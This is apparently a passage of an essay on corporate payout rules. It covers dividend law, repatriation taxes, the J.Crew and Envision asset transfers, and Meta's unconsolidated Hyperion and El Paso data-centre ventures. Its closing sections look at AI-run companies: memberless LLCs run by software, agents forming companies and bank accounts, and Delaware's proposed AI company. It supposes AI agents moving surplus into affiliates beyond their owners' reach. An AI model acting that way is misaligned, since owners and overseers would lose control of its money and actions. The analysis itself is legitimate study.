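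ICAEW's *Introduction to the Law on Dividends* (2020), a guide from the accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains that many listed companies are holding companies that do no trading themselves. They can distribute only the profits that their subsidiaries have passed up to them, usually through several layers of other companies. Suppose a subsidiary earns 100 and pays a dividend of 30 to its parent, which earns nothing else. The consolidated accounts show a profit of 100, but the parent can distribute only 30.

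Declaring a dividend inside the group may not be enough, because the parent can count money a subsidiary owes it only if the subsidiary is able to pay within a reasonable time and the parent expects it to do so. ICAEW warns that debts between group companies sometimes fail this test.

A 2017 European Union directive similarly limits a public company's distributions to its own profits and available reserves, after deducting its losses. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guidance on Company Capital and Financial Accounting for Corporate Sustainability* notes that groups decide on distributions at group level, using consolidated accounts, although the law generally regulates each company separately.

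These laws protect creditors by stopping shareholders from taking out money that creditors may need. They limit dividends but don't require directors to pay any. A payout rule that borrowed their terms might require a company to pay out, say, 60 percent of its "distributable profits". Managers could then reduce the payout to zero by leaving all the profits in subsidiaries.

British law is stricter about disguised payments. A company that sells a building to a sister company for less than it is worth, or pays a sister company's expenses, may have made a distribution, whatever the documents call it. The fee of 50 in the earlier example might count as a distribution if the affiliate belonged to a shareholder. Even then, the dividend rules would forbid the fee only if the company had too little profit to cover it, and they would not entitle the other shareholders to a matching payment.

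Delaware uses a different test. A company there can pay dividends out of "surplus", which Delaware law defines as the amount by which its net assets exceed its stated capital, often a nominal sum. If it has no surplus, it can still pay dividends out of profits from the current or previous year. Directors can value the assets themselves instead of relying on the balance sheet. In 1997 Delaware's supreme court upheld a share buyback by the supermarket company Smith's Food & Drug Centers, even though the company's balance sheet showed negative net worth, because the directors had good grounds for believing the business was worth more.

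A Delaware parent can therefore count the full value of its shares in a subsidiary, including any cash the subsidiary has kept. In the example of the subsidiary that earned 100, the parent could lawfully pay a dividend before receiving anything from the subsidiary, though it would still have to find the cash, perhaps by borrowing. Delaware directors have more freedom to pay dividends than British directors do, but the test doesn't require them to pay any.

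Britain may also drop its profit test. The UK Government's *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026), a consultation open until November 30, proposes replacing the rules on distributable profits with a solvency test. *UK Government issues long-awaited consultation on modernising corporate reporting*, from ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, says directors would have to confirm that a dividend would not undermine the company's solvency. It adds that the government rejected a similar idea before the 2006 Act. Holding companies would presumably work less to move profits up the chain to make a dividend lawful, but a solvency test would still limit what directors may pay.

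### Why cash built up abroad

Until 2018 the United States taxed its companies' foreign profits at up to 35 percent, with a credit for foreign taxes. A company that earned $100 abroad and paid $20 of foreign tax owed another $15 to the United States. On most business profits, it owed the $15 only when the foreign subsidiary repatriated the money, or sent it home.

Foley, Hartzell and colleagues (2007), in *Why do firms hold so much cash?*, tested whether this tax helped explain the large cash holdings of American multinationals. Firms that faced higher repatriation taxes held more cash, and they held it abroad, in the subsidiaries whose profits would be taxed most heavily if repatriated. Other explanations for holding so much cash, such as saving for bad times, don't predict that a firm will keep it in those particular subsidiaries.

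Delaying repatriation does not in itself save a firm money if it must pay the tax eventually. Suppose a subsidiary has an amount *X* to send home, the repatriation tax rate is *t*, and money earns an annual return *r* after tax in either country. If the firm repatriates now and invests the rest for *n* years, it ends up with *X*(1 − *t*)(1 + *r*)ⁿ. If it invests abroad for *n* years and then repatriates, it has *X*(1 + *r*)ⁿ(1 − *t*), which is the same. A firm gains by waiting if it expects *t* to fall, and Congress cut the rate sharply in 2004 and again in 2017.

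Accounting rules gave managers another reason to wait. A company that declared its foreign profits indefinitely reinvested abroad did not have to deduct the future American tax from its reported earnings. If it repatriated the money, it would have to report the expense.

The money was "abroad" mainly in a legal sense. *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits* (Smolyansky, Suarez and Tabova, 2019), a note by Federal Reserve economists, reports that the subsidiaries had invested most of it in American bonds and similar securities. Repatriation only changed which company in the group held the money, but a parent that used it for dividends, buybacks or investment at home had to pay the tax.

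Shareholders could still receive cash if the parent borrowed. In 2013 Apple had about $145 billion in cash and securities, of which about $102 billion was in foreign subsidiaries. It kept the foreign cash abroad and took on more debt, selling $17 billion of bonds to help pay for dividends and buybacks.

### What the 2004 tax holiday released

In October 2004 Congress gave companies one year to bring foreign profits home at a reduced tax rate. They could exclude 85 percent of the money from tax, which cut the top rate from 35 percent to 5.25 percent. In the earlier example, the extra tax on the $100 of foreign profit fell from $15 to $2.25.

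Repatriations rose from an average of $62 billion a year between 2000 and 2004 to $299 billion in 2005, then fell to $102 billion in 2006. Supporters of the law had said it would create more than 500,000 jobs. To qualify, a company had to use the money for purposes such as hiring, research or investment in the United States. The law excluded dividends, share buybacks and executive pay.

Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes (2011), in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, used confidential government data on multinationals to study what firms did with the money they repatriated during the tax holiday. They identified firms for which the holiday was valuable by two features that predated it: low foreign taxes, and subsidiaries that were holding companies or were in tax havens. Comparing firms by how much they repatriated could have been misleading, since a firm might bring money home because it already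 planned to invest. Average repatriations by firms with both features rose from $23.4 million in 2004 to $122 million in 2005, while those by other firms rose from $17.2 million to $31.9 million.

The researchers found no increase in domestic investment, employment or research spending at the firms that responded to the tax cut, even at those that seemed short of money or had lobbied for the law. Each extra dollar repatriated was associated with another $0.60 to $0.92 paid to shareholders, mostly through buybacks. These estimates are imprecise. For buybacks alone, the central estimate was $0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $0.06 to $1.51. A simpler calculation from the totals gives a similar result. Firms that repatriated in 2005 brought home $207 billion more than in the previous year and paid shareholders $139 billion more, or $0.67 for each extra dollar.

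Firms could do this legally. Suppose a company had already set aside 50 for a factory. It could pay for the factory with 50 of repatriated cash and use the original 50 to buy back its own shares. Its records would show that it had spent the repatriated cash as the law required. The same substitution would weaken a payout rule that tracked particular sums of cash instead of the firm's total.

Some parents also put new capital into their foreign subsidiaries while the subsidiaries paid old profits back to them at the low tax rate. The firms that repatriated $259 billion in 2005 put $104 billion into foreign subsidiaries during 2004 and 2005. Some of the repatriated cash may therefore have replaced cash that the parents had recently sent abroad.

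The increase in payouts appeared only at firms with stronger corporate governance, which Dharmapala and colleagues judged mainly by how few takeover defences a firm had. At the roughly one-quarter of firms with the most defences, repatriation had almost no effect on payouts, and the researchers could not tell what those firms did with the money. Jensen's theory predicts this pattern, since managers who are hard to remove can keep cash even when paying it out costs little. At the better-governed firms, though, tax seems to have been the main obstacle, so a large foreign cash balance was not by itself evidence that managers wanted to keep the money from shareholders.

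### Taxing profits wherever they are

The 2004 holiday was temporary, so it gave companies a reason to let foreign cash build up again and hope for another. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of December 2017 removed the incentive to wait. It imposed a one-time tax on the profits companies had already accumulated abroad, at 15.5 percent on cash and other liquid assets and 8 percent on the rest. Companies owed the tax whether or not they brought the money home, and could pay it over eight years.

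Before the change, a company with $100 of cash in an untaxed foreign subsidiary owed $35 if it repatriated the money and nothing while it left the money abroad. Afterwards it owed $15.50 either way, so repatriating the cash no longer changed the tax bill. The Act also largely exempted foreign subsidiaries' future dividends from American tax.

In 2018 companies repatriated $777 billion, about 78 percent of the cash they were estimated to hold abroad at the end of 2017. Smolyansky and colleagues examined the 15 non-financial companies with the largest foreign cash holdings, which held about 80 percent of the total. These companies' buybacks rose from $86 billion in 2017 to $231 billion in 2018, while their dividends hardly changed. They also reduced their debt by $84 billion.

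Investment by the same companies rose from 2.3 to 2.8 percent of assets, but it had already been rising for several years. Buybacks rose much more sharply, and the increase as a share of assets was notably larger than at other big companies. The Act also cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, so some of the increase may have come from higher after-tax profits. The 15 companies sold securities and ran down cash worth about $225 billion, close to what they spent on buybacks, although the economists warn against treating the two sums as the same money.

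Look-through taxation taxes an owner on an entity's income before the entity distributes it. Partners in an American partnership, for example, owe tax on their share of its profits even if the partnership keeps the cash. Since 1962 the United States has taxed parent companies this way on some of their foreign subsidiaries' income, especially investment income that is easy to move between countries. The 2017 Act added an annual minimum tax on much of the rest. Congress revised that tax in 2025, raising its basic rate from 10.5 percent to about 12.6 percent starting in 2026.

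Look-through taxation removes one reason to leave money in a subsidiary but doesn't force anyone to pay it out. A company that has already paid the tax can still keep the cash, as the poorly governed firms may have done after 2004. A payout rule could go further and count a subsidiary's surplus as the parent's before the subsidiary distributes it. It could treat the affiliates of an AI-run organization the same way, but whoever enforced the rule would need to know who owned or controlled each entity, as a tax authority does.

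### J.Crew moves its name

Companies have also moved assets into "unrestricted" subsidiaries, which are exempt from most of the limits in their loan agreements. These limits usually cover how much the borrower and its "restricted" subsidiaries can borrow, invest elsewhere or pay to shareholders. Lenders also generally have no claim on an unrestricted subsidiary's assets. There are good reasons for the exemption. For example, a company might want to start a risky new business with separate lenders. The parent's consolidated accounts still include the subsidiary because the parent controls it.

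Lenders limit the value of the assets that borrowers can move into unrestricted subsidiaries. The loan agreement provides several allowances, known as "baskets", each of which permits a certain amount of investment for a certain purpose.

The clothing retailer J.Crew, which two private equity firms had bought in 2011, owed about $1.5 billion on a loan secured by its assets, including its brand. Its parent also owed more than $500 million on notes due in 2019. The noteholders ranked behind the lenders because they had no claim on the operating company. In December 2016 J.Crew began moving the brand in two steps:

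- It transferred 72 percent of the trademark rights, which it valued at $250 million, to a restricted subsidiary in the Cayman Islands that had not guaranteed the loan. It used two baskets, of $150 million and $100 million, to cover the full amount.
- The Cayman subsidiary passed the rights to an unrestricted subsidiary. A separate clause allowed it to reinvest, without limit, whatever it had received as an investment.

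The second clause became known as the "trap door". The $150 million basket applied only to investments in restricted subsidiaries, so J.Crew could not have used it to send the brand directly to an unrestricted one. A separate clause permitted each step, and together the steps took the brand outside the lenders' security.

In 2017 the subsidiary that now owned the J.Crew brand issued notes secured on it, and J.Crew's parent gave holders of its old notes $250 million of the new ones, along with shares. This moved them from behind the lenders to first in line for the brand. J.Crew then paid the subsidiary a licence fee to use its own name. The fee cancelled out in the consolidated accounts, but it moved cash from the companies that owed the loan to the one that owed the new notes.

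Most of the lenders accepted the transfer in return for better terms. Others sued, and in 2018 a New York court dismissed most of their claims but let some proceed. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, and its lenders took over the company.

### Envision moves a business

Envision Healthcare, which the private equity firm KKR bought in 2018, used the same kind of exemption on a much larger scale. Envision supplied doctors to hospitals and owned AmSurg, a chain of outpatient surgery centres and its more valuable business. In the spring of 2022 it moved about 83 percent of AmSurg into unrestricted subsidiaries. AmSurg then took on more than $2 billion of debt, including $1.1 billion from two outside investment firms, which gained the first claim on those surgery centres.

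Envision's original lenders had lent against both businesses, but those who did not take part in the new deals now depended mostly on the weaker one for repayment. Envision filed for bankruptcy in May 2023 with more than $7 billion of debt, and the reorganization separated AmSurg from the rest of the company.

Unrestricted subsidiaries can weaken the pressure that Jensen expected debt to put on managers, because they let managers borrow from one group of lenders against assets already promised to another. At J.Crew and Envision, this delayed bankruptcy but did not prevent it. Neither company had a surplus in Jensen's sense, and lenders, not owners, lost access to the assets. Owners may even benefit from such a transfer if it delays a takeover by lenders. Managers could use the same method to shelter surplus from owners, by moving an asset to a subsidiary that is included in the consolidated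 accounts but not covered by the contract's restrictions.

### The clauses lenders demanded

After 2016 lenders began asking for a "J.Crew blocker", a clause meant to stop the borrower from moving important intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary. Many also asked borrowers to remove the trap door. A narrow blocker only forbids the company to label a subsidiary unrestricted while that subsidiary owns important trademarks or patents, so the company can label the subsidiary first and transfer the property later. A broader blocker also forbids the later transfer and any exclusive licence that would have the same effect.

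Even a broad J.Crew blocker would not have protected Envision's lenders, because most of AmSurg's value was in its surgery centres rather than its intellectual property. After 2022 some lenders asked for a single limit on the total value that a borrower could move to unrestricted subsidiaries, regardless of the type of asset or how many baskets the borrower combined. Such a limit covers more cases, but the borrower usually values the assets itself. A company that values a business at 100 when it is worth 200 can move twice as much as the lenders intended.

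In 2024 the software company Pluralsight, owned by Vista Equity Partners, moved intellectual property to a restricted subsidiary that had not guaranteed the company's loans. The usual blocker, a clause that mentions only unrestricted subsidiaries, did not apply. Vista lent the subsidiary about $50 million, which helped Pluralsight pay interest to its existing lenders. Those lenders took control of the company later that year, and other lenders began asking for clauses that cover any subsidiary outside the guarantee.

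The French telecoms group Altice France is closer to the case of surplus, because the asset was cash. It sold its media business and most of its data centres and arranged for unrestricted subsidiaries to hold the proceeds, which creditors could see but had no right to. In March 2024 it told creditors they would have to accept losses if they wanted the group to reduce its debt. Under a 2025 agreement, they cut the debt from about €24 billion to €15.5 billion and received 45 percent of the company's shares.

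The new clauses have made the earlier transactions harder to repeat under loans that include them. But borrowers with several competing lenders can refuse or narrow the clauses, and protection in 2026 still differs from loan to loan. Each clause also tends to describe the last transaction that hurt lenders, so it may not cover one that is structured differently.

### Writing the scope of a payout rule

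A payout rule based on consolidated surplus would avoid the gap in British dividend law, but it can require a parent that owns only part of a subsidiary to pay out more than it can obtain. Suppose a parent with no cash of its own owns 51 percent of a subsidiary with a surplus of 100. Other shareholders receive 49 percent of any dividend the subsidiary pays, so the parent can receive at most 51 of that surplus.

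| The parent must pay its shareholders 60 percent of | Payment required from the parent | Dividend the subsidiary must pay to fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own surplus | 0 | 0 |
| The whole consolidated surplus | 60 | 117.6 |
| Its share of the consolidated surplus | 30.6 | 60 |

Under the first version, managers can keep everything by leaving it in the subsidiary. The second requires a dividend larger than the subsidiary's entire surplus. The third works, and the subsidiary's other shareholders receive 29.4, also 60 percent of their share. The third version counts the money once, at the top, so companies in a pyramid can't each keep part of every dividend that passes through them.

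The rule also has to make the parent obtain the subsidiary's cash. A parent that controls a subsidiary's board can normally have it declare a dividend, but the subsidiary may lack distributable profits or its loan agreement may forbid the payment. Some of these obstacles are genuine, but managers can create others by having the subsidiary take out a small loan that strictly limits dividends. The rule could exempt only obstacles that existed before it took effect, or require a parent that can't obtain the cash to borrow instead, as Apple did.

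## AI data-centre ventures kept off the balance sheet, 2025–2026

J.Crew and Envision put assets beyond their lenders' reach, but their consolidated accounts still included those assets. Meta is building a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana through a venture it does not consolidate. Meta manages the construction, will rent the whole campus and has guaranteed much of its value, but it has concluded that it does not control the venture under the power test FASB adopted after the financial crisis.

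### How Meta financed Hyperion

In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build and own the Hyperion data-centre campus (Meta, 2025). The funds own 80 percent and Meta 20 percent, and each side pays that share of the development costs. These costs total $27 billion and cover the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment.

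Meta transferred the land and unfinished buildings to the venture, the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta. Blue Owl raised part of its money by selling debt to the bond investor PIMCO and others.

According to Meta's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), the leases begin in 2029 and commit the company to about $12.31 billion over their first four years. Meta can then extend them to a total of 20 years, which would bring the cost to about $62 billion if the rent never changed. But American accounting rules count an optional extension only if the tenant is reasonably certain to use it.

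Investors would normally hesitate to finance a campus for a tenant that could leave after paying less than half the construction cost. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. Each property has a threshold value, and the thresholds initially total about $28 billion and fall over time. If Meta leaves a property worth less than its threshold, and certain other conditions are met, Meta must pay the difference.

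The starting threshold is slightly higher than the campus's development cost, so at first the guarantee would cover almost any loss in value. The investors still bear the risk that the guarantee's conditions are not met, that Meta cannot pay, or that the campus loses value after the threshold falls.

### What Meta could lose

At the end of March 2026, Meta recorded its stake in the venture at $2.37 billion on its balance sheet. In a note to the accounts, it put its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion, about 19 times as much.

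| Part of Meta's exposure | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Value of its stake | 2.37 |
| Initial lease commitments | 12.31 |
| Guarantee at its highest threshold | about 28 |
| Money it still has to contribute | about 3.3 |
| Total | 45.99 |

Meta published the total and the first three amounts, and the fourth is the total minus those three. The total is the most Meta could lose, rather than a forecast of its loss. Meta would lose all of it only if it paid four years' rent for a campus it could not use, then left when the property was worthless and the threshold had not fallen.

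Three accounting rules keep most of this exposure off Meta's balance sheet. Meta does not consolidate the venture, so it reports none of the venture's debt. It will not record the rent on its balance sheet until the leases begin. It has also recorded no liability for the guarantee, because it does not consider a payment probable.

A stricter consolidation test would change only the first of these, and Hyperion is a small part of what Meta has promised to pay. At the end of March, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun. The Insider's *Meta потратит $279 млрд на аренду дата-центров ИИ* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives $279 billion for the end of June. Meta also had $237.67 billion of other contracts it could not cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and data centres. Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026) reports that Meta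 had $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments by the end of September.

Meta raised its planned investment in the Hyperion campus to more than $50 billion in July, according to *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026), so its exposure may also rise.

### Why Meta does not consolidate the venture

Meta treats Hyperion as a variable interest entity, so Meta must consolidate the venture only if it has both power over Hyperion and a significant stake in its results. The guarantee makes it hard to deny that Meta's share of the losses could be significant, and Meta's published reasons for not consolidating the venture address only power.

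Meta first had to decide which of the venture's activities matter most. It considered the venture's purpose and design, and what might change the value of the property or the cash it produces, including possible payments under the guarantee. It chose remarketing the campus, which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta then concluded that it has no power to direct this work and is therefore not the primary beneficiary. The Blue Owl funds, as majority owners, presumably have that power.

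The lease figures give this reasoning some support. The initial four-year commitments cover only 46 percent of the development cost. The rest, and any profit, must come from renewals, other tenants, buyers or the guarantee.

Meta may also have real doubts about staying. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026) that the company was confident it could use the capacity it was building in 2026 and 2027. She was less sure about 2028 and beyond, and said Meta wanted the flexibility to increase or reduce its capacity. The Hyperion leases begin in 2029, so Meta will face its first renewal decision in about 2033.

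### The case for consolidation

The venture needs a new tenant only if Meta leaves, which is Meta's decision. Meta also manages the construction and the property, which should affect how much another tenant would pay for it. A defender of the accounting could point out that any large tenant can decide whether to renew its lease without controlling its landlord, but few tenants also build the property, manage it and guarantee its value.

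The guarantee may make Meta less likely to leave when demand for data centres is weak. Suppose that by 2033 the threshold has fallen to $24 billion and the campus is worth $8 billion. Leaving would cost Meta the $16 billion difference. Renewing for another four years at the same rent would cost $12.3 billion, give Meta the use of the campus, and allow the threshold to fall further, so Meta would probably renew. If demand from other companies raised the campus's value to $30 billion, Meta could leave without paying anything. The option to leave is therefore worth least when Meta is most likely to have too much capacity, and remarketing may matter less than Meta assumes.

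Meta's share of the risk is also large compared with its stated power. It pays a fifth of the development cost, about $5.4 billion, but the guarantee starts at $28 billion. That mismatch is a warning sign under FASB's rules, though accountants may still decide that Meta lacks power.

Meta can treat its departure as a serious possibility and still say it will probably not have to pay under the guarantee, because a payment requires both that Meta leaves and that the campus is then worth less than the threshold. If there is a 50 percent chance that Meta leaves, and a 40 percent chance that the campus is then worth less than the threshold, the chance of a payment is only 20 percent. On those figures, a renewal would not be reasonably certain and a payment would not be probable. Outsiders cannot check such estimates from the published accounts.

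Under FASB's earlier test of expected losses, Meta might instead have been the primary beneficiary, depending on the probabilities, because its guarantee could absorb most of any fall in the campus's value.

Meta's auditor identified the decision not to consolidate as a critical audit matter, a label for material questions that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. The auditor also gave an unqualified opinion, which means it considered the accounts fairly presented. A critical audit matter is not an objection, but it alerts investors to a judgement that another accountant might have made differently. Enron's investors had no such warning about Arthur Andersen's concerns over the LJM partnerships.

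### A second campus in El Paso

In July 2026 Meta (2026) and the investment firm BlackRock announced a similar venture to build and own a campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta will again manage the construction and the property, and will be the only tenant at first.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Outside owner of 80 percent | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Development cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
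| Outside owner's initial cash | about $7 billion | about $4.9 billion |
| Initial payment to Meta | about $3 billion | about $1 billion |
| First lease term | 4 years | 4 years |
| Longest total lease | 20 years | 20 years |
| Starting guarantee threshold | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
| Expected start | 2029 | 2028 |

The payment to Meta brings each side's contribution into line with its ownership share. At El Paso, Meta agreed to contribute land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion and receive about $1 billion back, leaving about $1.3 billion in the venture. BlackRock's $4.9 billion is close to 80 percent of the combined $6.2 billion.

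The debt financing was $12.5 billion according to the announcement, while Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the arranging banks, gives $12.6 billion for the securities offering. Both figures are about 90% of the development cost and slightly below the guarantee's starting threshold. If Meta left early and the conditions for payment were met, the guarantee could therefore cover a loss almost as large as the debt.

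Meta had already disclosed in its accounts that in March it approved a plan to contribute data-centre assets carried at $1.48 billion to a third party for joint development, a sign that another venture was coming. These were probably the El Paso assets, though Meta did not name the site.

The two companies did not announce how Meta would account for the El Paso venture. The day after the announcement, an analyst described Meta's backstops for both campuses as "off-balance sheet obligations", and Li did not dispute the description. She replied that the ventures let Meta review its needs every four years and that the value of the backstop falls over time, and she referred him to the company's published disclosures.

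### What the senators asked for

In January 2026 a group of senators wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of American financial regulators. They asked the council to investigate AI companies' debt and to use its powers to obtain data from financial firms. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, they argued that Hyperion's structure conceals Meta's true financial condition and lets the company borrow more than it otherwise could. They noted that Meta announced a bond sale of up to $30 billion only days after announcing the venture.

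Consolidating the Hyperion and El Paso financing could increase Meta's reported long-term debt by up to about half. Meta (2026) reported long-term debt of $83.66 billion at the end of June. The senators put the money raised for Hyperion at nearly $30 billion, most of it debt.

The accounts Meta has published since the letter give the amount of the guarantee and the maximum exposure, so "conceals" is still too strong a word for them. An analyst can add the venture's debt back to Meta's own. Meta has also borrowed heavily in its own name. Its long-term debt rose by almost $25 billion between March and June, nearly as much as Hyperion is expected to cost. This weakens the idea that Meta uses ventures mainly to hide its borrowing, but it fits the senators' claim that such structures allow more borrowing overall.

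The senators were mainly concerned that losses could spread from AI companies to their investors. They noted that state pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania had invested in a $7 billion Blue Owl fund for digital infrastructure. At Hyperion, Meta's guarantee would absorb much of an early fall in the property's value before it reached outside investors, but a financially weaker tenant could not offer them the same protection.

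The senators also objected to circular deals. The chipmaker Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity and buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised that through 2032 it will buy capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. The senators argue that such deals can disguise how much demand comes from other customers. A shareholder that makes such a promise may still not have enough power over the other company to be required to consolidate it, so investors need to know about the contract itself.

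Meta has a similar obligation to a cloud provider. It may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of capacity over five years, less whatever the provider sells to other customers.

FASB began researching investments in data infrastructure in April but has not changed the power test. Meta has turned to its shareholders as well as lenders. Li told analysts in July that the company had no plans to announce for selling stock to finance its investments. In October, it planned to sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for AI infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*).

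### Debt and buildings, not hidden surplus

Hyperion is useful evidence of how the consolidation test works. It provides little evidence about whether AI agents would try to keep money from owners, because human managers negotiated these ventures and Meta disclosed the main terms.

The ventures are also a poor place to keep surplus. They hold buildings and borrowed money, and they initially paid cash to Meta. If Meta deliberately overpaid rent to Hyperion, the money would go to a venture 80 percent owned by the Blue Owl funds. Managers who wanted to build a reserve would need a partner with a much smaller share.

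Meta has little spare cash to hide. Its free cash flow, which it measures as operating cash flow minus capital spending and principal payments on finance leases, fell from about $12.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $784 million in the second. Meta (2026) reported negative free cash flow of $2.12 billion for the third quarter.

These figures subtract all capital spending, whether or not it was worth making, so they do not measure surplus in Jensen's sense. If the data centres turn out to be poor investments, part of the money spent on them was surplus that Meta could have paid to shareholders. The senators quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledging that the company might end up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars". Meta spent $12.75 billion buying back shares in the first quarter of 2025 and nothing in the same quarter of 2026, while its dividends barely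 changed.

The oil companies Jensen described also spent their cash on projects that reduced shareholders' wealth, but they did so openly, so better consolidation would not have stopped them. A payout rule can prevent such spending only if someone other than the managers judges whether an investment is worth making, or if the rule requires payment regardless of the firm's plans.

In the first quarter of 2026, Meta reclassified $5 billion of money-market funds as restricted, to be held in escrow under a multi-year purchase agreement. This is the closest thing to sheltered cash in its accounts, and it is unrelated to the ventures. Meta expects to regain use of the money when it meets its obligations under the agreement. The $5 billion remains on the balance sheet but outside the line for cash and cash equivalents, so a payout rule based on that line alone would exclude it. Meta appears to have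 an ordinary commercial reason for the escrow, but a firm that made the same kind of agreement with a friendly supplier could set aside cash without creating a new entity.

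## Companies formed and run by AI agents, 2014–2026

Human managers set up every entity described so far and decided where its money went. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law already allowed software to run a company with no human owner who could overrule it. In 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new legal form for companies run by AI agents, and a financial firm began advertising a service that lets an agent form a company and open a bank account for it.

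### A company with no members

Bayern's argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form. Its owners, called members, write an operating agreement that sets out who makes which decisions. They can let a computer program's output determine some of those decisions. Many businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that only software calculates.

Members can normally amend the agreement and overrule the program. To remove that power, a person would take three steps:

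1. Form an LLC as its only member.
2. Write an operating agreement that gives the program's decisions legal effect and keeps the company in existence if it has no members.
3. Transfer assets to the company and resign.

The second step depends on state law. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern points to a model statute on which more than 20 states have based their LLC laws. Under it, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but he reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. He also cites New York's law, which allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

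A memberless company run by a program could hold surplus indefinitely, because it would have no owner entitled to a dividend. The same is true of a ring of companies that own all of one another's shares. Managers of another firm could also move its cash into a memberless company if they could influence the program that ran it.

Lawyers who hear the argument often reply that a court would call the result absurd or find that legislators never intended it. Bayern answers that legislators have been giving software more authority, and cites a Vermont law that lets an LLC use blockchain technology for some or all of its governance. He also doubts that a suitable case would reach a court, because someone who sells a house to such a company has no right to see its operating agreement and little reason to complain if the company pays.

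The wording of New York's statute is a more serious difficulty. It gives the last member's legal representative 180 days to agree to continue the company and to the admission of a new member. A court could conclude that an operating agreement may extend this deadline but not abolish it.

Bayern's last reply matters more for surplus because it does not require an LLC with no members. One cooperative person could remain the only member and promise by contract never to change the operating agreement. The company would be legally ordinary, but the software would still control its money.

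Lynn LoPucki, a law professor then at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted much of Bayern's legal argument and found it alarming. In his 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*, he predicted that such companies would do best in crime, where having no human controller to punish is an advantage. He also argued that they would be hard to regulate, because American states often did not know who controlled the companies they registered, and a company could move to another jurisdiction if its own became strict. He based his argument on company law rather than on cases. His point that states often do not know who controls a company applies equally to an affiliate that holds surplus.

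### Where the law still requires a person

Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be human, so an AI agent can prepare and carry out a corporation's decisions but cannot sit on its board. An LLC does not need a board, which is why Bayern chose that form.

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an agent could be used to raise money or buy companies. Government Technology reports that she thought an agent probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" built into the state's rules. That limit applies only to forming a company, so a person can sign the documents and then leave an agent in charge.

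Courts and shareholders can hold a human director responsible, but this does not ensure that the director examines payments to affiliates. Enron's directors were all human, and they gave the LJM deals little scrutiny.

### One prompt, one company

On May 28, 2026, Meow, which provides business bank accounts, announced that AI agents could form companies through its service. According to *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026), an agent can set up an LLC, corporation or partnership in any American state, open a bank account for it, get a payment card and send its first invoice, all in one conversation. This is Meow's description of its own product, and the announcement does not include how many agents have done this.

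The announcement also describes more human involvement than its title suggests. By default, an agent cannot move money on its own. The customer decides whether it can make transfers and sets limits for each payment and each day. Sensitive steps go through a secure link outside the chat, and Meow logs the agent's actions alongside people's. An agent could send surplus to a new affiliate only within the limits a person had set.

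Those limits help less if the customer is the manager who wants to keep the surplus from the owners. Meow encourages customers to give each agent, product or project its own company and account, so that a failure in one does not affect the others. This separation is legitimate, but it could make an extra affiliate look routine. An unexplained company is easier for an auditor to miss among 300 than among three.

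### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware was the legal home of 68 percent of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). The state's AI proposal began with a legislative resolution. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission then formed a subcommittee to design a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies can test AI agents under relaxed rules, according to the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

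In July 2026 Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the chief executive of the legal AI company Norm Ai, presented the plan to a wider public in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. They argue that companies will use autonomous agents whatever the law says, and that if American law has no place for these agents, the business will move offshore or to anonymous networks that no court can reach. They say a legal entity would give injured parties someone to sue and make the agent's conduct traceable.

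The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company's business. The company could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, but could not engage in banking.

Each AIC would have exactly one member, either a person or a Delaware business entity. The member would have to supply enough cash at the start and add more whenever the company's capital became inadequate. In return, the member would not be liable for the company's debts merely because it owned the company. The member would lose some of this protection if the company was undercapitalized. Even if the company had enough capital, the member could be liable if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or knowingly let the company operate outside its stated purpose.

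The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action, and the member could see any record the company kept. The draft also presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. At Enron, investigators could often establish what a payment was but not why someone had made it. Under this presumption, a court would not need direct evidence that an agent meant to deprive the owner of money if that result was reasonably foreseeable.

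A committee of state officials, lawyers and AI specialists would decide which companies could take part. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the programme would close 30 months after it began. An AIC would have to tell the other side of any deal that it was part of a temporary trial the state did not endorse. It could test its product only on other organizations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals.

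### How an AIC could hold surplus

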